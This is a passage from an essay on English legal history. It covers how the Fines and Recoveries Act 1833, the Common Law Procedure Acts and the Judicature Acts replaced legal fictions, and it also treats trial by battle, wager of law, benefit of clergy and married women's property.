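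Under section 34, the son needed the protector's consent to dispose of the farm completely. Without that consent, he could still sign and enrol a deed, but the deed bound only his own descendants and produced a base fee. The Act thus reproduced the results of both old lawsuits.

| Method | Who had to take part | Son's descendants | Cousin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common recovery, 1830 | Father, son, lawyer, friend, crier | Lose their claim | Loses his claim | Full ownership |
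| Fine, 1830 | Son, friend | Lose their claim | Keeps his claim | Base fee |
| Deed with consent, 1834 | Son, father | Lose their claim | Loses his claim | Full ownership |
| Deed without consent, 1834 | Son | Lose their claim | Keeps his claim | Base fee |

Under sections 19 and 35, the son could enlarge a base fee into full ownership by a second deed. He needed the protector's consent if there still was a protector, but after the father's death there usually was not. A buyer who had taken a base fee therefore needed the son, or the son's heir, to be willing to sign again. If the buyer also acquired the cousin's interest, section 39 enlarged the base fee automatically.

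Section 36 gave the father "absolute Discretion" in using his veto and provided that he was not a trustee of the power, so a court of equity could not interfere. Under section 37, the usual equitable rules against profiting from such a power did not apply to his dealings with the son, so he could apparently ask for something in return for his consent, such as a new settlement of the farm. But any agreement to withhold consent was void, and he could not withdraw his consent once he had given it.

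The Act also made the veto more personal than it had been. If the father had sold his life interest to a stranger in 1830, the stranger would have held the freehold in possession, and the son would have needed the stranger's help with a recovery. If the father sold it in 1834, he remained the protector. Under section 22, he kept this role even if he had gone bankrupt or the rents all went to pay debts. Section 29 preserved the position of people who had bought before the change, as long as their interest lasted.

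The new rule probably suited landowning families very well. The old one had protected whoever held the freehold, and the family only indirectly. Now a father could lose all his income from the farm and still have a say in whether his son broke the entail. This is hard to describe as confirming existing practice, because it separated the veto from the property that had given rise to it.

Section 32 also gave the person making a settlement a new power to appoint up to three protectors in place of the life owner, and to arrange for others to succeed them. The Lord Chancellor took the place of a protector who became insane, and the Court of Chancery took the place of one convicted of treason or felony.

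Section 27 generally stopped a bare trustee from acting as protector, since there was little point in giving a veto to someone with no interest of his own in the land. But under section 31, a bare trustee did become the protector if the settlement was older than the Act and the family would have needed him for a recovery.

Section 11 excused the absence of a very similar trustee, apparently because it repaired transactions that families had already completed and relied on. Section 31 concerned future transactions, so there was still time to ask the trustee. Some families may also have chosen him because they wanted a cautious outsider to have a say.

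The drafting left a gap between two cut-off dates. Section 27 excepted settlements dated up to 31 December 1833, but section 31 covered only those made before the Act passed on 28 August. For settlements made in the four months between, the reader has to work out the trustee's position from the general rules.

### Married women, bankrupts and the Crown

Couples had also used fines to convey a wife's land. The court examined the wife in private to check that she agreed, so this part of the sham lawsuit served a real purpose, and the UK Parliament kept it. Section 77 allowed a married woman to dispose of land by deed as if she were single, provided that her husband joined in the deed and she acknowledged it as the Act required.

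Under sections 79 to 90, the wife produced the deed and acknowledged it before a judge, a Master in Chancery or two commissioners, who questioned her apart from her husband about whether she understood it and freely consented. If she did not consent, the deed was void as far as it concerned her. The Act provided for standing commissioners for every county and special ones for women who were ill or abroad. An officer of the Common Pleas kept the certificates of acknowledgment and an alphabetical index of the couples.

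Section 91 let the Common Pleas dispense with the husband's agreement if, for example, he was insane, in prison, missing, or living apart from his wife. Otherwise his agreement was still required, and the Act left his control over his wife's property in place.

If the son went bankrupt, section 56 let an official sell the entailed land by deed for his creditors. The father's veto still applied, so without his consent the buyer received a base fee. This buyer was better off than someone who had bought directly from the son, because under section 60 the base fee automatically became full ownership once there was no longer a protector.

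Many of the other clauses adapted the scheme to other kinds of property. Copyhold land, which people held through the records of a manor, kept its own procedure under sections 50 to 54, and entry on the manor's rolls replaced enrolment in Chancery. Section 71 extended the new power to money that trustees were supposed to spend on land that would be entailed.

Section 18 preserved some entails that nobody could break. One group came from a statute of Henry VIII's reign, *An Act to embar feigned Recovery of Lands wherein the King is in Reversion*, which protected land that would return to the Crown when the entail ended. Recoveries could still defeat other people's interests. Parliament had therefore described recoveries as "feigned" in the title of a statute nearly three hundred years before the 1833 Act.

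### What Parliament ratified and what it added

The main provisions of the 1833 Act come very close to being a ratifying statute. A father and son who agreed could already turn an entail into full ownership, and a son acting alone could cut off his own descendants. The Act let them do the same by deed, with the same effect on the cousin, and without the friend, the crier or the lawyer's temporary ownership.

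The Act left the cousin slightly worse off. Before 1834 he might have benefited if the son died between law terms, if a clerk misdescribed a field, or if the family forgot about an old trustee. Blackstone had wanted to preserve the first chance by requiring a deed made in term time, but the Act allowed the son to sign on any day of the year. Sections 8 and 11 removed much of the benefit of past mistakes. The Act did not compensate people like the cousin, though politicians had readily accepted that court officers deserved compensation for their lost fees.

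The law had protected these chances, though they were not very valuable and it would have been strange to keep a bad procedure just to preserve them. Even a careful statute that confirms existing practice may have to decide what to do about the old form's accidental effects, because some people will have benefited from them.

The more important addition is the protector, who holds the veto. Parliament had to notice that an odd procedural rule was giving fathers a veto and decide whether to keep it. It kept the veto, so it had to specify who held it, what happened if the holder sold his interest or lost his mind, and whether a court could overrule him. The old procedure had settled some of these questions without debate. If Parliament had only replaced recoveries with a deed, sons would have gained much more power.

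The 1833 Act also brought smaller gains, including more secure farm leases. An earlier statute had allowed the holder of an entail to grant certain leases, but they did not bind the people who took the land after his line ended. The Act let a holder in possession grant a farmer a lease of up to 21 years that did bind them, without enrolling it. A tenant with that security had more reason to spend money on improving the land.

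### The later history of entails

The Act left entails legal, and families continued to create them. Topham describes the usual marriage settlement, which gave the husband a life interest and his eldest son an entail. The son could not break the entail before he was 21, and could not break it completely during his father's life unless his father agreed. If he died childless without breaking it, the land went to his next brother. A family that wanted to keep its estate together had to persuade each generation to settle it again.

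In 1924 the UK Parliament repealed many of the Act's provisions, including section 11, the rule requiring enrolment, and the clauses that had given vetoes to bare trustees under old settlements. It also repealed section 2, which had banned fines and recoveries, presumably because anyone was by then unlikely to try to bring one.

The *Law of Property Act 1925* then reduced the estates in land that could exist at common law to two: full ownership in possession and the lease for a term of years. From then on, an entail could exist only in equity, with someone else holding the legal title on trust. The family in the example could still have had an entail, but it would no longer have made the son the legal owner of the farm.

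New entails could still be created until the *Trusts of Land and Appointment of Trustees Act 1996* banned them in documents taking effect from 1 January 1997. If someone now tries to grant an entail, the document instead creates a trust under which the property belongs absolutely to the intended recipient. If the landowner in the example had died in 1998 leaving the same will, the son would have been entitled to the whole farm, subject to his father's life interest. The cousin would apparently have had no claim, and the son would not have needed a deed to defeat one.

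Parliament did not convert the entails that already existed, and the core of the 1833 Act remains in force for them. The holder of an old entail still relies on section 15 to break it, and needs the protector's consent if there is a protector. Parliament has since updated the office of protector, so that the Court of Protection takes the place of a protector who lacks the mental capacity to manage his affairs.

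## How invented writs, parties and allegations were removed, 1832 to 1875

Nobody brought a common recovery to settle a real dispute, so Parliament could replace it with a deed. Most other fictions were used in genuine lawsuits over debts, goods and land, which had to continue without them. Parliament removed these fictions in stages between 1832 and 1875.

### One writ for ordinary claims

The Court of Common Pleas was the proper court for an ordinary debt, but by 1830 a creditor could also sue in the other two common-law courts. The King's Bench pretended that the defendant was already in custody, and used an invented trespass in Middlesex to support this. The Exchequer pretended that the creditor owed money to the king and could not pay it until the defendant paid what he owed.

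The Uniformity of Process Act 1832 made both fictions unnecessary by providing the same writ for personal actions in all three courts. Lord Tenterden, who introduced the bill, presided over the King's Bench, which had gained much business from its fiction. According to Hansard, he told the Lords that the judges had already drawn up rules to spare litigants "much delay, labour, and expense", and that the bill had a similar aim. The King's Bench had little to lose, since the Act let it hear the same kinds of case without the fiction.

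The 1832 Act left at least one pretence in place. If a defendant ignored the writ, the claimant could enter an appearance for him, and the case continued as if he had answered. The UK Parliament repealed this rule in 1852. Under section 27 of the Common Law Procedure Act, a creditor claiming a fixed sum could instead get judgment against an absent defendant if he had set out the debt on the writ and could show that he had served the writ. The defendant could still ask to reopen the case if he explained his absence and had a real defence.

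### The sixty actions for land

Section 36 of the Real Property Limitation Act 1833 next abolished the old actions for land, which claimants had been abandoning for more than two centuries. Maitland mentions that Edward Coke, a leading judge under James I, already regretted their decline. The volume of law reports in which Coke said so contained only four such actions.

The oldest actions were very slow. Parties could delay a case by sending excuses for not coming to court, and in some forms a party could suspend it for a year and a day by taking to his bed. A few of these actions still allowed trial by battle in theory. Later forms were quicker, but they confined the jury to a narrow question fixed in advance, and the pleading rules made technical mistakes easy.

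Ejectment avoided most of these problems, but an owner could lose the right of entry it depended on without losing his title. For example, if an intruder died in possession and his heir inherited, the owner might no longer be allowed to enter and would have to use one of the old actions. Maitland called such cases "possible rather than probable". Claimants still brought a few of the old actions in the nineteenth century, so section 36 had some practical effect.

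### John Doe's lawsuit

Ejectment began as a remedy for tenants. A farmer with a fixed-term lease could use it against someone who threw him off the farm. In the fourteenth century he could recover only money, but by the end of the fifteenth the courts were also returning the land for the rest of his lease. Blackstone pointed out in book 3, chapter 11, *Of Dispossession, or Ouster, of Chattels Real* that neither the writ nor the claimant's formal statement contained a request for this. He thought the common-law judges had copied the courts of equity, which had started ordering it first.

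Leaseholders now had a better remedy than owners, the action of ejectment, and owners wanted to use it. To do so an owner needed a tenant, because he could not claim that he himself had been ejected. Maitland explains that the law already gave owners their own actions and expected them to use those. Ejectment also put the occupier at greater risk, because it was a kind of trespass, and the court could imprison or outlaw a defendant in ways that the old land actions did not allow.

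At first the claimant used a real lease. He had to enter the land to sign and seal it to a friend, because it was an offence to convey land that somebody else possessed. The friend stayed until the occupier, or an accomplice of the claimant, turned him out, and then sued whoever had done it. If the ejector was an accomplice, the court insisted that the occupier receive notice, because he might otherwise have lost his land in a lawsuit between two of the claimant's friends.

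Around the 1650s, Chief Justice Rolle introduced a version in which nobody had to go to the land. Blackstone illustrated it with a claimant named John Rogers and an occupier named George Saunders. He thought the tenant in the story should be a real person and complained that lawyers often invented one. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Legal Papers of John Adams, volume 1* describes the familiar version, in which the imaginary John Doe sued Richard Roe, "an equally nonexistent ejector". With those names, Blackstone's example would have gone as follows.

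1. Rogers's lawyer writes a statement of claim for Doe. It says that Rogers leased the land to Doe for a term of years, that Doe moved in, and that Roe threw him out.
2. Saunders receives a copy with a letter from Roe. Roe explains that he has no title and will not defend the case, and advises Saunders to do so or lose possession. Maitland says that Roe's counterpart signed himself "your loving friend".
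3. Saunders asks the court to let him replace Roe as defendant. If he does nothing, Doe wins against Roe and the sheriff removes Saunders.
4. The court agrees on condition that Saunders admits three things at the trial: the lease, Doe's entry, and the ejection, with Saunders himself now the ejector.
5. Doe would otherwise have to prove those three things and Rogers's title. After the admissions only the title remains, so the jury decides whether Rogers had a right to the land.
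6. If he did, the court orders the sheriff to give possession to Doe, which in practice means Rogers.

The lawsuit depended on the condition in the fourth step. Without it, Saunders would always have won, because nobody could prove a lease and an ejection that had never happened. If he accepted the condition and then stayed away from the trial, Doe technically lost for lack of proof, but the court then entered judgment against Roe and Saunders still lost the land.

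The courts kept the fiction fairly close to what could have happened. Rogers could not use ejectment to claim a rent or the right to appoint a clergyman, because nobody can physically enter either. If the land was empty, he still had to go there and grant a real lease.

The judges were also open about the fiction. Blackstone quotes a 1758 resolution of all the judges that ejectment was a "fictitious form of an action" in which the owner was really suing the occupier. They said its purpose was to get the parties to a trial on the merits, and that the court controlled how the parties used it.

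Some lawyers became fond of the fiction. A North Carolina court, in an opinion reproduced on case.law, called the invented lease, entry and ejection "a beautiful illustration" of the principle that legal fictions harm nobody. The court also complained that a litigant had tried to pervert the fiction. In England, the fiction could harm landlords. If Saunders was only renting the land, he might ignore Roe's letter or secretly cooperate with Rogers, and his landlord could lose possession without knowing about the case. Parliament therefore required tenants to pass the papers on to their landlords, with a penalty of three years' rent if they didn't.

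### The same claim in 1853

Suppose Rogers instead sues a year after the Common Law Procedure Act 1852 is passed. His lawyer obtains a writ that names Rogers as the person claiming title and Saunders as the person in possession. Under section 169, as enacted, the writ requires Saunders to appear within sixteen days to defend his possession, with a warning that he will otherwise lose it. Roe used to give him much the same advice, but it now comes from the court.

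If Saunders appears, the case can go to a jury without further written pleadings. Section 180 made the main question whether the writ's statement of Rogers's title was true. As before, Rogers wins without proving his title if Saunders fails to come to the trial. Saunders's landlord can still join the case and defend it.

The ejection was usually invented, but it had to be proved in the few cases where one co-owner had shut out another. If Rogers and Saunders own the land together, each is entitled to be there, and Rogers has no complaint unless Saunders has actually shut him out. Parliament therefore had to treat these cases separately. Section 188 allowed Saunders to admit Rogers's share and deny the ejection, and section 189 required the jury to decide whether it had happened.

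The old procedure had another side effect that helped claimants. Each lawsuit described a new lease and a new ejection, so a claimant who lost could invent another lease and try again. The Act left the effect of a judgment unchanged, so losing claimants apparently kept this advantage even though the reason for it had disappeared.

### Debts, lost goods and invented titles

The 1852 Act also removed false statements from lawsuits that did not concern land. Section 49, headed "Fictitious and needless Averments not to be made", required pleaders to leave out statements that nobody had to prove. Claimants suing over goods had commonly said that they lost the goods and the defendant found them, even when they knew how the defendant had got them. Creditors had said that a debtor made a separate promise to pay, whether or not he had.

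Defendants used fictions too, including "express colour", which section 64 made unnecessary. Suppose Saunders had cut the hay in a field and Rogers sued him for trespass. Saunders wanted the judges to rule on a legal point about who owned the field, rather than leave the whole dispute to a jury. If he said only that the field was his, the court would treat this as a roundabout denial of the trespass, which was a matter for the jury. He therefore had to invent a title for Rogers that looked plausible but was bad in law, such as a deed from a former owner that had never taken effect. The judges could then explain why Saunders's title was better.

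Other clauses made it less risky to choose the wrong form of action. A claimant no longer had to name one in the writ, and under section 41 he could combine most kinds of claim against the same defendant. Under section 222, judges had to allow any amendment needed to decide "the real Question in controversy between the Parties". If a case might count as either a broken contract or a wrong such as negligence, section 74 protected a defendant who had a good answer but had treated the case as the wrong kind.

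These were large improvements for claimants, but Parliament had only made the old forms easier to use. Section 41 still excluded ejectment and replevin, an action to recover wrongfully seized goods, often seized for rent. A lawyer in 1853 still thought of his client's case as debt or trespass, though he no longer had to name the form in the first document.

### New York and Ireland

New York had gone further four years earlier. Its constitution of 1846 abolished the state's Court of Chancery, and in 1848 the legislature adopted a Code of Procedure, usually called the Field Code after its principal author, David Dudley Field. The Code abolished the forms of action and the distinction between lawsuits at law and in equity, and created a single "civil action". Claimants had to state the facts in ordinary language that a person of common understanding could follow.

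The New York legislature did in one code most of what took Parliament until 1875, but the state's courts kept some of the old distinctions. In *Goulet v Asseler* (1860), New York's highest court held that some differences between actions were real and could not be abolished by statute. The case depended on the difference between directly taking someone's property and harming it indirectly, which the common law had treated under separate forms called trespass and case. The court thought this difference still affected what the claimant had to prove, even though the two forms were gone.

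Parliament passed a similar but more thorough reform for Ireland in 1853, a year after the English Act. One purpose stated in the preamble to the *Common Law Procedure Amendment Act (Ireland) 1853* was to stop the "Variety of Forms of Action" from defeating substantial justice. Section 5 made the special forms unnecessary, and section 6 replaced nine of them with one "Personal Action".

Section 6 had to specify which claims people could bring in the new action, so Parliament listed the nine old forms of action and allowed any claim that could have been brought under one of them. An Irish claimant no longer had to choose a form, but his lawyer still had to know whether one would have fitted the claim. Parliament would have found it difficult to draft the section any other way without writing out the whole law of contract and civil wrongs.

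### The Judicature Acts

The Judicature Acts, which came into force in England in 1875, replaced the three common-law courts, the Court of Chancery and several others with a High Court whose judges could all apply both law and equity. Before then, a defendant with a good equitable defence to a common-law claim often needed an injunction from Chancery to stop the lawsuit. As late as 1852, Parliament tried to make these injunctions more effective by requiring other courts, in section 226 of the Common Law Procedure Act, to halt any case brought in defiance of one.

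The new procedure ended the forms of action. Maitland describes a writ that only ordered the defendant to appear within eight days. On the back, the plaintiff's lawyer wrote a line or two in his own words, such as "The plaintiff's claim is £1000 for money lent". The writ no longer fixed how the rest of the case would proceed. Maitland warned students that a lawyer could still do a client serious harm by choosing badly, but thought it was harder than before to lose a good case completely.

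By 1875 most of the fictions had already gone. The Judicature Acts were an important reform, but they mainly removed real boundaries between kinds of claim and between courts, so they provide little evidence about how fictions end.

Maitland's counts of about 72 forms in 1830 and about 12 in 1874 give a similar impression. His descriptions of the individual actions roughly account for both totals.

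| Type of action | 1830 | 1874 |
|---|---|---|
| Old actions for land, abolished by section 36 | 60 | 0 |
| Ejectment | 1 | 1 |
| Dower, and disputes over appointing a clergyman | 3 | 2 (the new actions of 1860) |
| Personal actions | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 73 | 12 |

The nine personal actions were the most used, and none of them was abolished before the Judicature Acts. Forms that claimants had already abandoned were much easier to abolish than those they still needed.

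### Did the old forms survive their abolition?

Maitland wrote that the forms of action "still rule us from their graves". He meant partly that students could not understand the law of land without knowing the forms, and partly that many of the separate rules each form had collected outlasted the procedure.

Some traces of the old forms of action are only words. In detinue, the action against someone who wrongly kept another person's goods, a defendant who lost could either return the goods or pay their value. The claimant could not be sure of getting the goods back, so medieval lawyers said there was no "real" action for goods. This is why English lawyers still call land real property and a car personal property. Detinue remained the name of a civil wrong until Parliament abolished it in 1977, a century after it had ceased to be a form of action.

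*Letang v Cooper* (1965) shows that the old categories could have practical consequences. In 1957 Mr Cooper drove his car over Mrs Letang's legs while she was sunbathing on the grass by a hotel car park. She did not sue until 1961. A 1954 statute set a three-year limit for personal injury claims in actions for "negligence, nuisance or breach of duty", so she was too late to sue for negligence. Her lawyers argued instead that the accident was a trespass to her person, for which she had six years.

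The trial judge agreed with her, but she lost in the Court of Appeal. Lord Denning quoted Maitland's remark about the graves and replied that the courts had since "shaken off their trammels". He considered the old distinction between direct and indirect harm obsolete, and said that a defendant who injured someone unintentionally could be sued only in negligence. Lord Justice Diplock, more cautiously, accepted that people might still describe the same facts as either trespass or negligence, but held that a claimant could not gain three years by choosing the more convenient name.

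*Letang* seems to count against Maitland's view, but the House of Lords departed from it in *Stubbings v Webb* (1993). It held that a deliberate assault was not a "breach of duty" within the time limits. Victims of sexual abuse therefore had six years to sue, counted from adulthood if the abuse happened in childhood, and courts could not extend that limit. People with negligence claims had a shorter period that courts could extend. The House of Lords overruled *Stubbings* in *A v Hoare* (2008) and returned to the approach in *Letang*.

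Medieval procedure was only partly to blame for this. Parliament had written the time limits in 1954, and the judges in *Stubbings* were trying to interpret them. But trespass and negligence were available as separate categories because lawyers had inherited them, and for fifteen years the difference determined whether some people could have their cases heard.

### Law and equity in one court

The older dispute about the Judicature Acts is whether they merged law and equity or only the courts that applied them. The 1873 Act provided that equity should generally prevail if the two conflicted, but did not state that they had become one body of rules.

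*Walsh v Lonsdale* (1882) was an early test. A landlord agreed to lease a mill for seven years, with a year's rent payable in advance on demand, but the parties never signed the deed that the common law required. The tenant did not pay when the landlord demanded the rent, so the landlord seized his goods. At common law the tenant held the mill only from year to year, without the term about advance rent. In equity he held it as if the promised lease had been granted. The Court of Appeal said that there was now only one court, in which the equitable rule prevailed, and held that the landlord could seize the goods.

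Seizing goods for rent was a common-law remedy, but the landlord was using it under a lease that existed only in equity. Before 1875 he would have had to go to Chancery first to have the lease properly made. The case can be read either as a shortcut to the result he would eventually have reached or as a new rule that had existed in neither common law nor equity.

In his 1902 textbook on equity, Walter Ashburner compared common law and equity to two streams that run in the same channel without mingling their waters. In the House of Lords in 1977, Lord Diplock called this metaphor mischievous and deceptive and said that the waters had surely mingled. Some Australian lawyers thought he was quite wrong, and called the idea that a court could now mix rules and remedies from the two systems as it liked the "fusion fallacy".

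Whether a duty comes from common law or equity can affect the damages for breaching it. In *Harris v Digital Pulse* (2003), two employees of a Sydney web-design company had secretly taken work for themselves, and the trial judge ordered them to pay extra damages as a punishment. The common law allows such damages for some wrongs, but the employees had breached a duty of loyalty that came from equity. A majority of the New South Wales Court of Appeal cancelled the award. The dissenting judge saw no good reason for the two kinds of wrong to have such different remedies.

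Ashburner's view fits the wording of the Judicature Acts better, because they deal mainly with how courts administer law and equity. But it is hard to see why judges who apply both every day should never let one influence the other, and differences in remedies should be justified by more than which court granted them before 1875.

The trust would make complete fusion of law and equity difficult. If Parliament had recognised only one kind of ownership, it would have had to decide whether the trustee or the beneficiary was the owner and what became of the other's rights. The Judicature Acts kept both kinds of ownership, and English courts still treat the trustee's title and the beneficiary's interest as separate.

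## Forms thought dead that still had effects

When Parliament abolished the old actions for land in 1833, it allowed for the few claimants who might still need them. It had good reason to be careful, because fifteen years earlier a man accused of murder had gone free after demanding trial by battle, which most people thought had died out centuries before.

Trial by battle and wager of law, a way of defeating a claim for debt by oath, are good tests of whether Parliament can safely leave a form alone once its substance has moved. Both were disused procedures, whereas benefit of clergy was a fiction by which courts treated convicted laymen as clergymen to avoid hanging them. The rule that gave a wife's property to her husband was an ordinary legal rule in full force, though richer families had found a way around it.

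### Trial by battle

On 27 May 1817 Mary Ashford, a 20-year-old servant from Warwickshire, drowned in a pit. Abraham Thornton, who had left a dance with her the night before, admitted having sex with her but denied killing her. Several witnesses placed him miles from the pit at about the time she died, and in August a jury acquitted him in six minutes.

The acquittal was very unpopular, and Mary's brother William challenged it with another old procedure, the appeal of murder. This was a private prosecution that the dead person's widow or heir could bring within a year and a day, even after an acquittal, so Thornton again faced hanging.

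In November 1817 Thornton pleaded not guilty before the King's Bench, said he was ready to defend the plea with his body, and threw down a glove. If Ashford picked it up, the two men would have to fight. Thornton would hang if he was beaten, but go free if he won or held out until sunset.

Ryan Keating's commentary for the University of Birmingham cites a historian's finding that nobody had claimed the right to trial by battle since 1638. That is true only of England, because a defendant in Dublin had tried it in 1815. Thornton's barrister told the judges he had advised battle because prejudice against his client was so widespread. Keating thinks the law favoured the stronger man, since Thornton was powerfully built and Ashford's lawyers described their client as weak. But Keating also points out that Thornton had already been acquitted once and was arguably the more vulnerable of the two.

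Ashford's lawyers argued unsuccessfully that trial by battle was obsolete. According to Hansard, John Copley, a barrister and MP, later told the Commons that Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, had replied to one of them that the procedure had never been repealed and was therefore still law.

Ashford's lawyers relied on an exception to trial by battle for cases in which the accused was obviously guilty. In April 1818 the judges held that the exception did not apply. According to the headnote to *Ashford v Thornton*, the evidence had to leave "no possible doubt" of guilt, and strong suspicion was not enough. Thornton could also use his alibi and earlier acquittal in reply. Ellenborough thought the timing made it impossible for Thornton to have committed the murder. Ellenborough disliked trial by battle, but said the court had to apply the law as it stood.

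Thornton's right to trial by battle ended a prosecution that would otherwise have gone to a second jury. Ashford would not fight, so the court released Thornton.

The Attorney General brought in a bill on 9 February 1819 to abolish both the appeal and the battle. According to Hansard, he admitted that the law would probably have stayed as it was if the case had not drawn his attention to it.

Sir Francis Burdett, a radical MP, agreed that trial by battle should be abolished but wanted to keep the appeal of murder. The king could pardon a murderer whom the Crown had prosecuted, but not one convicted on an appeal, so Burdett valued the appeal as a check on corrupt pardons. His example was the Kennedy brothers, who he said had escaped hanging because their sister was Lord Sandwich's mistress. *Right of Appeal*, a contemporary article in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, accused the Attorney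 General of using an obsolete mode of trial as a pretext to take away an ancient right.

Copley replied that the victim's widow had brought an appeal against the Kennedys but dropped it for 500 guineas. The prisoners' barrister, John Dunning, had advised counting out the money in front of her and throwing it into her lap. Burdett had just cited Dunning's description of the appeal as a pillar of the constitution. The story suggests that a rich defendant could buy his way past the remedy, though it does not show that Burdett was wrong about pardons.

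Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, had a better reason for abolishing appeals and trial by battle together. According to Hansard, he told the Lords in June that under the old law people who brought appeals had to risk their own lives. If Parliament abolished only trial by battle, which nobody used, appeals would become more powerful, because a relative could put an acquitted man on trial for his life again without that risk.

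The argument had limits, since a woman or a citizen of London could already refuse to fight, and the City petitioned to keep the appeal. But Eldon was right that the two rules could not simply be considered separately.

The Commons rejected Burdett's proposal by 66 votes to 4, and *An Act to abolish Appeals of Murder, Treason, Felony or other Offences* became law on 22 June 1819. The Act described the appeals as oppressive and trial by battle as "a Mode of Trial unfit to be used". It also abolished trial by battle in the writ of right, an old action for land in which hired champions fought for the parties. Eldon described a case from about 1570 in which the champions appeared before the judges but never fought.

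The MP Charles Tennyson objected that the ban would apply to lawsuits already in progress. He thought it wrong to change the law retrospectively over a danger that had not arisen for 250 years. The Attorney General knew of no such lawsuit but insisted on the clause. He said that if Ashford had chosen to fight, Parliament would have had to pass a retrospective law to stop the fight.

According to a later story, Parliament rushed the Act through because someone else had demanded a battle. The bill had been before the Commons since February, so a new demand could have hurried only its last stages.

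Eldon mentioned that Scotland did not need the Act, because Scottish courts accepted that a law could lapse through long disuse. English courts did not, so a procedure could go unused for generations and still be available to litigants.

### Wager of law

A defendant who waged his law swore that he did not owe the money and brought eleven other people to swear that they believed him. The claim then failed without going to a jury. In his 1828 speech, reported in Hansard, Brougham observed that the eleven needed to know the defendant but not the facts, and that the less they knew, the more readily they would swear.

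Wager of law was available as a defence only in some kinds of lawsuit, including the old action of debt on an informal contract. Creditors avoided it by suing for breach of a promise to pay, a claim that went to a jury. In 1602 the judges confirmed in *Slade's Case* that a creditor could do this even if the debtor had made no separate promise. The alleged promise, one of the false statements that Parliament removed in 1852, had originally protected creditors from wager of law, and they kept alleging it for two centuries partly because of a defence that hardly anybody used.

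A creditor who chose the action of debt still risked the defendant waging his law. In *King v Williams* (1824) the defendant did so, and asked the King's Bench how many people he had to bring with him. The judges refused to help him revive an obsolete procedure and told him to bring as many as he thought sufficient, but they did not forbid him to use it. He prepared to bring eleven, and the claimant abandoned the case.

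Brougham told the Commons about another recent case, in the Common Pleas, where the oldest lawyers did not recognise the defence and were about to object to it when they found that it was perfectly good. He wanted Parliament to abolish all obsolete procedures of this kind, because they "lie hid or unheeded" until somebody uses them unjustly. This is a stronger argument for abolition than untidiness, because a disused procedure can be more dangerous than a common one, since the other side will not have prepared for it.

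Almost nobody used wager of law by the time Parliament abolished it in section 13 of the *Civil Procedure Act 1833*, but it was still blocking claims. Courts had refused to let creditors bring the action of debt against a dead debtor's executors, because the debtor might have waged his law and his executors could not do it for him. Section 14 allowed these actions.

The abolition also took a defence away from honest defendants. A man who had repaid a loan in cash, with no receipt and no witness, could no longer answer the claim with his own oath. There were probably very few such men, and the old defence had protected dishonest debtors equally well, but they had no substitute for eighteen years, until parties in the common-law courts were allowed to give evidence on their own behalf in 1851.

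### Benefit of clergy

In the twelfth century the Church won the right to deal with clergymen accused of serious crimes. The royal courts later tested whether a man was a clergyman by having him read, usually a verse from Psalm 51. A layman who could read the verse, or had learned it by heart, was treated as a clergyman and avoided the gallows.

Parliament gradually turned benefit of clergy into a rule about sentencing. From 1489 a layman could claim it only once, and officials branded his thumb so that later courts would know he had used it. From 1576 the courts no longer handed him over to the Church, and could imprison him for up to a year. Parliament extended the benefit to women during the seventeenth century and dropped the reading test in 1706. After that, convicts no longer had to pretend to be clergymen, though the plea kept its name.

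Benefit of clergy still saved lives in 1770, when a Boston jury convicted two British soldiers of manslaughter for the shootings known as the Boston Massacre. Manslaughter was a felony, and the common-law penalty was death. The soldiers claimed benefit of clergy, and the court had their thumbs branded and released them.

Parliament relied on the fiction when it made new criminal laws. When it wanted first offenders to hang, it made the crime a felony "without benefit of clergy". Otherwise, a first offender would normally escape hanging. From 1718 judges could also send many of those who claimed the benefit to the American colonies for seven years. The distinction between capital and lesser felonies therefore depended on a medieval privilege that had lost almost all connection with the Church.

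If Parliament had simply abolished benefit of clergy, people convicted of minor felonies would have faced execution. The Criminal Law Act 1827, one of Peel's reforms, avoided this by replacing the fiction with the rule that already applied in practice. Section 6 abolished the privilege. Section 7 limited the death penalty to felonies that Parliament had already excluded from the benefit or later made capital. For felonies with no other fixed punishment, section 8 provided up to seven years' transportation or two years in prison, and judges could also order whipping for men. A second felony could lead to transportation for life.

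The statute abolishing benefit of clergy was a ratifying statute, much like the Fines and Recoveries Act, and needed similar care. The old exclusions from the privilege still determined who could be hanged after the privilege was gone. Anyone who looked only at the absurd pretence that a thief was a priest would have missed this effect.

The 1827 Act that abolished benefit of clergy did not clearly end a similar privilege for peers. A statute of 1547 had given them this privilege without any reading or branding, and in 1776 the Duchess of Kingston used it to escape punishment for bigamy. The question of whether it survived came up in 1841, when the Earl of Cardigan was to be tried for wounding a man in a duel. The House of Lords acquitted him because of a gap in the evidence, and Parliament abolished the peers' privilege that year.

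### Married women's property

At common law a husband became the owner of his wife's money and goods, including anything she earned during the marriage. He also took the rents of her land, though he could not permanently sell it without her agreement. A wife who ran a shop had no legal right to the takings, and her husband's creditors could seize her stock.

The courts of equity had allowed a way around this since about the end of the sixteenth century. Before a wedding, the bride's father could give property to trustees for her "separate use", and the courts made the trustees pay the income to her, not her husband. He might still bully or charm her into handing it over, so in the late eighteenth century lawyers added the restraint on anticipation, a clause that prevented a married woman from selling the property or signing away income before it was due.

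A. V. Dicey gave the classic account of the Married Women's Property Acts of 1870 and 1882 in *Lectures on the Relation between Law and Public Opinion in England* (1905). Dicey thought that the equity judges had in practice created "one law for the rich and another for the poor". Wealthy fathers paid for settlements that protected their daughters' property, while everyone else's daughters lived under the common-law rule. The Acts gave all wives roughly the same protection as those settlements. On this account, Parliament mostly extended a scheme that judges had already tested.

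The first Act did so only in part. From 1870 a wife kept her wages, certain savings and investments, and gifts of money up to £200 by deed or will. A woman who married in 1875 with £1,000 in cash would still have lost it to her husband. Under the 1882 Act, women who married from 1883 onwards kept everything they owned or later acquired, without needing trustees, and women already married kept whatever they acquired from then on.

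Later historians have corrected Dicey's account. Amy Louise Erickson found in *Women and Property in Early Modern England* (1993) that couples well below the gentry had also made agreements to protect the wife's property, so the division between rich and poor was less sharp than Dicey suggested. Susan Staves, in *Married Women's Separate Property in England, 1660–1833* (1990), doubted that equity had steadily made wives more independent. Judges sometimes restricted what a wife could do with separate property, and settlements often kept her family's wealth away from her husband and his creditors.

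Dicey also gave judges much of the credit for a change that women had campaigned for. Lee Holcombe's *Wives and Property* (1983) describes that campaign, which Barbara Leigh Smith and others began in the 1850s with petitions carrying about 26,000 signatures. The Commons passed a broad bill in 1870, but the Lords cut it down to the narrower list. Mary Lyndon Shanley's *Feminism, Marriage, and the Law in Victorian England* (1989) adds that even the 1882 Act did not make wives fully equal to single women. A wife could contract only to the extent of her separate property, so a creditor could not hold her personally liable in the ordinary way.

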